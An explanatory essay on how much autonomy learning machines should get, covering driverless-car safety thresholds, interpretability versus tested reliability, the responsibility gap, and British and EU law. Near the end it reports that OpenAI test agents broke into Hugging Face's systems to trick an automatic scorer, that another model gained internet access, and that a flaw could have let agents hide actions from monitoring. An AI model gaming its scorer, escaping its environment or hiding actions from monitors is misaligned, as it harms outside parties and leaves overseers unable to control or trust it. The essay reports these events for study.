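When the A-Lab's software misread an X-ray pattern, chemists lost some time, but a driverless taxi or a machine that prescribes drugs can injure somebody who never agreed to take part in a trial. Evidence can show how often such a machine goes wrong, but people still have to decide what error rate is acceptable, whether anyone must be able to explain the machine's decisions, and who is responsible for the harm.

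### Slightly better than the average driver

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, made the best-known case in 2017 for allowing driverless cars once they are somewhat safer than the average human driver. They modelled 500 possible futures, and in none of them did waiting for nearly perfect cars save more lives in the long run. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures for the United States:

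| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough formula shows where the difference comes from. The number of lives saved in a year is about

D × s × r,

where D is the number of deaths there would be without the cars, s is the share of miles they drive, and r is how much safer they are. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If D stays at that level, cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer save 185 people a year. Cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit of early release therefore comes decades later, when the cars are both common and very safe.

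Early release matters mainly if it brings that time closer. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would improve faster the more they drove, and thought it implausible that they could improve as quickly without widespread use. Waymo's record is some evidence against this, because the company reached its estimated 82% reduction in injury crashes with fewer than 4,000 cars. A regulator might get much of the improvement by allowing a small fleet, without letting millions of people buy a car that drives barely better than they do. But Waymo needed public roads to achieve that reduction, so its record doesn't support keeping driverless cars off the roads until they are nearly perfect.

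Kalra herself thought the right threshold probably lay between the two extremes, because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. Her own figures give an idea of how large that risk would have to be. Suppose that a backlash after early release would end the technology for good before it had saved anyone, and that late release carried no such risk. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 1 − 580,000/1,100,000, or 47%. So far, backlashes have been narrower than that. Cruise lost its Californian permits in 2023 after its car dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis the following year, but Waymo kept expanding. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a company that makes driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the study.)

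A fair comparison also has to include how people behave once they are used to the machine. ACM Ubiquity's *Can Robots Be Trusted?*, an essay first published in 2015, accepts that the practical test is whether machines lead to better outcomes overall. But it retells a case from a San Francisco hospital, where an automated system that had reduced medication errors overall gave a teenager 38 times the right dose of an antibiotic. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse had all let the dose through, partly because the system was so reliable. Bob Wachter, a doctor at the hospital, proposed that everyone involved be able to stop the process and that the hospital reward them for doing so.

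### Why many people ask for more

An average can improve while some people become worse off. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 90 people in cars and 10 pedestrians a year, and that driverless cars would kill 30 people in cars and 20 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrian deaths double, and pedestrians get none of the convenience of the cars. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued that a good average is not enough if a company shifts risk onto vulnerable people, or if its cars drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person.

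Whether people consent to a machine's risks also matters. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, estimated in *Science* in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. A driverless taxi's passengers choose to take its risks, unlike a child crossing the road in front of it.

The best reply is that pedestrians never consented to drunk or distracted drivers either, and that delaying driverless cars also kills people who had no say. If driverless cars make everyone safer, the lack of consent seems to wrong no one. But this reply fails in the imaginary city above, where pedestrians could reasonably object. Regulators could require that driverless cars make no major group of road users less safe, and test this separately for each group. Waymo would probably pass the test for pedestrians on its own figures, but it has had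 too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether it would pass for them.

Surveys suggest that the public wants much more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people about different levels of traffic risk. Some judged risks from self-driving cars, and others judged the same risks from human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally acceptable, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths or injuries. Half of the respondents hoped for about one-hundredth of today's risk. Waymo's estimated reductions of 82% to 95% meet the first standard but fall well short of the second.

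A fleet of Waymo's present size is too small to check the stricter standard for deaths. Demonstrating a rate one hundredth of the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the RAND mileage study would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 130 years at 4 million miles a week.

*How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) traced these demands partly to overconfidence. Its three studies, with 4,566 participants, found that people tend to think they drive better than average and therefore want a car that is safer than they believe they are. Many of them must be wrong, but a driver who really has half the average risk would increase it by 80% by switching to a car only 10% safer than average (0.9/0.5 = 1.8), so it is sensible for her to refuse. The average is a better guide to the risk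 people face from other drivers, though that risk also depends on whether the cars replace mostly careful drivers or drunk ones.

Public trust is low but seems to depend on what people are asked to trust. The motoring organisation AAA found in early 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used them regularly, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% felt more excited than concerned.

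A government can use these figures to estimate how much resistance it will face. They are weaker evidence of how safe a machine should be, because few respondents can have known much about any particular machine's record.

### Explanation or tested reliability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that a good record is often not enough. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argued that people should be able to follow the reasoning of a model that affects someone's liberty or health. She objected to using a second program to explain the model's decisions afterwards. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it would be just as complicated, and if it matched in 90% of cases, it would be wrong about the other 10% and nobody would know which they were. Her example was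 heat maps that mark the parts of a photograph an image network relied on. For one picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

Rudin wanted models that are simple enough to understand. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its questionnaire covers more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues obtained similar accuracy from a few rules that use only age, sex and the number of previous offences. A defendant can check those three facts, but a typing error among 130 might go unnoticed. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain important decisions if an understandable one performs equally well.

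In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued against requiring medical AI to explain its decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. They have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, but trials later showed that the treatments were useless or harmful. London therefore believed regulators should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in a defined use. He thought that requiring explanations as well might make diagnoses less accurate.

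In the 1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, trained on the same records, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same rule and decided not to use it, since hospitals relying on it might have sent those patients home.

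Testing the network on more records from those hospitals would not have exposed this fault, because those records would have contained the same pattern. This is Rudin's best argument. London can answer that using the records was the wrong test, since the purpose was to change who got intensive care, and that a trial of the new policy would have exposed the fault. He is right about that, but the trial would have exposed it through patients' deaths, which anyone reading the simple rule could have prevented.

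Rudin's proposal also depends on an understandable model doing as well as an opaque one, which often isn't the case. For tables of facts about people, simple models frequently do as well as complicated ones. For photographs of the retina or a busy street, nobody has shown this in general, although Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with familiar examples. When an understandable model does equally well, there is little reason to use the opaque one. Otherwise, the case for London's position is strongest if testers can try the system under the conditions of its actual use, as the researchers did with IDx-DR. Even then, explanations help testers find out what to test.

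### Who answers for what a machine learned

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break an old link between control and blame. We normally hold people responsible for what they do only if they know enough about it and could have acted differently. The maker of an ordinary machine can foresee how it will behave, and an owner who ignores the instructions is to blame. But if a machine changes its behaviour through learning, the maker and the owner may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody may then be responsible in the full moral sense, and that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

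Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap arises depends on what people decide to accept. They can refuse to use a machine until somebody agrees to answer for it. The maker of IDx-DR agreed to do so by contract. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), pointed out that holding someone responsible can mean several things. Somebody can owe an explanation or have to put things right without deserving punishment.

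A simpler reply is that a company that releases a machine knowing it can't predict the machine's behaviour has made a choice, and can deserve blame for it. We blame an owner who lets a dangerous dog run loose, even if he didn't foresee which child it would bite. The same reasoning applies to most of the failures in the cases above. Uber, for example, could know that its operators looked at their phones without foreseeing Elaine Herzberg's path.

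Matthias's argument still applies to a company that took every reasonable precaution and could not have discovered the fault. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case. The same is true of a driver who crashes after an unexpected heart attack. The injured person can still receive compensation if the law requires someone to pay regardless of fault. The remaining gap is therefore mainly about blame, and it seems much smaller than Matthias feared.

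People can also put too much blame on the person nearest the machine when it failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, is an example, because prosecutors charged her and not Uber.

Some people want to prevent a gap by keeping a person in control. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013 in debates about autonomous weapons. It wanted to exclude arrangements in which somebody simply presses a button whenever a computer recommends it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), and gave two conditions:

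- The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, even when circumstances change.
- At least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for the result.

Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine all the time, which is an advantage because people do this badly. In Tempe, Uber clearly failed the first condition. Everybody involved would have wanted the car to avoid a pedestrian wherever she crossed, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. The second condition is harder to apply. Vasquez knew that she was supposed to watch, and her managers knew that operators often didn't, so it is not obvious that meeting this condition would have prevented the crash. Neither condition comes with a way to measure it, and a regulator would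 find it harder to count the human reasons a machine responds to than to count missed cases of eye disease.

### Whether more learning should bring more autonomy

Giving a machine more freedom as it learns more, as parents do with children, may seem natural. The best argument for this is that a machine that keeps learning could correct its own mistakes and adapt to new conditions without waiting for an update. Keeping a person in charge of every adjustment might slow the machine so much that the benefit disappears.

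The faster a machine changes, the less anyone can know about its current version. Suppose every Waymo car changed its behaviour each week in response to what the fleet had encountered. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so by the rule of three, even a week without a serious crash would show only that the rate was below 0.75 per million miles, while the human rate is 0.21. If earlier weeks didn't count as evidence, the fleet could drive indefinitely without a serious crash and never show that it was safer than human drivers. In practice, much of the earlier evidence would still be relevant, but engineers would have to test the changes to find out how much.

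Tested updates offer some of the benefits of continued learning with less of this problem. In a 2019 article on this dilemma, Boris Babic and his colleagues urged regulators to focus on continuous monitoring instead of treating approval as a single event. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, proposes six levels of trustworthiness, ranging from no evidence of trustworthiness to trustworthiness that lasts while the system changes under supervision. Each level applies only to a particular system, task and environment and to the evidence collected for them, so a robot might have a high level for moving boxes in one warehouse and none for lifting patients. Trustworthiness assessed this way seems a better basis for granting autonomy than how much, or how independently, the machine has learned.

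Systems that learn from reward give a further reason for caution, because they can find ways to score well that nobody thought to forbid. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI did not know for a week. At OpenAI's request, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting the answers. The score was a proxy goal, like output in Wiener's bottle factory. The incident is good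 evidence that a developer can lose track of what its system is doing. It is poor evidence of how often OpenAI's public products misbehave, because the agents lacked those products' safeguards. In September another OpenAI model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

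### What the laws require

Lawmakers have not settled on one of these positions. Britain has chosen a performance standard for cars, while the European Union relies on human oversight, individual rights and compensation.

| Law | Main requirement | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The government plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027 |
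| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively | Delayed until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024 | Makers must compensate people whom defective products injure, even without fault | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

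#### The careful and competent driver

The British standard is stricter than the one Kalra and Groves examined. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had listed "safer than the average human driver" as one of three options, but Parliament adopted the standard of a careful and competent driver. The Act also requires the government to write its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles make the roads safer overall.

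Since nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, regulators can instead ask what such a driver would do in a given situation. UN Regulation 157, an international rule for cars that keep themselves in a lane, includes a model of such a driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 to start braking, and 0.6 more to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, this driver would need about 42 metres to stop. If the model driver would avoid a crash, the automated car must avoid it too. Such a model makes the standard testable, but each kind of situation needs its own, and nobody has an equally simple model of how a careful driver interprets a police officer's wave.

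The Act also deals with much of the responsibility gap in advance. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. That person must still respond to a request to take over. This would make it much harder to treat somebody like Vasquez as the main culprit, though she was supervising a test vehicle that no government would have authorised as self-driving.

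#### Human oversight and its delay

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

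The Act mentions automation bias, but it requires only that supervisors can remain aware of their tendency to defer to machines, and knowing about a bias does not remove it. The duty would be stronger if makers had to measure how many of the machine's mistakes supervisors catch.

This duty was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review (2026), reports that the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The delay gives engineers time to write technical standards, which were late. Until then, companies can sell these systems without meeting the duty. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to separate rules, so even without the delay it would not have settled how much autonomy a driverless taxi should have in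 Europe.

#### The right concerning automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Even then, an organisation can automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. Except where a law sets its own safeguards, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

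The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. In 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that had produced the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

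This gives Rudin's argument some legal support, though the court did not require companies to use simple models. The patients London describes might sometimes be better off with a system nobody can explain, and a strict reading of the right could keep it from them. Britain has moved the other way with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows fully automated decisions more widely, as long as people can challenge them, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records.

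#### Paying for harm without proving fault

The new Product Liability Directive states that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this too difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the person shows they are likely. A court can also order the maker to disclose evidence.

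Under the directive, judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A maker also stays liable for defects caused by updates it controls. A company therefore can't escape liability by arguing that the machine taught itself, which closes most of Matthias's gap as far as compensation is concerned.

Makers usually don't have to pay if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. A fault like ALVINN's reliance on grass would probably not qualify, because ordinary tests could have found it. Harder disputes are likely to concern the meaning of "defective", since even a very good driverless car will sometimes crash. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so judges may have to decide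 whether to compare the car with an average driver, a careful one or the best competing machine.

#### Evaluators chosen by the companies they evaluate

British law will also allow government inspectors to investigate accidents involving automated vehicles, without assigning blame. The evaluators now entering AI companies, by contrast, work under agreements with those companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders need deep access because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, and that they should hold no shares in the company. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined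 details from METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can object publicly to the removals.

OpenAI's arrangement seems weaker. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four appeared to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued the company the same week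 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

Because the companies choose their evaluators, an evaluator may worry about losing access if it is too critical. Even so, outsiders have already found important problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood discovered a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.
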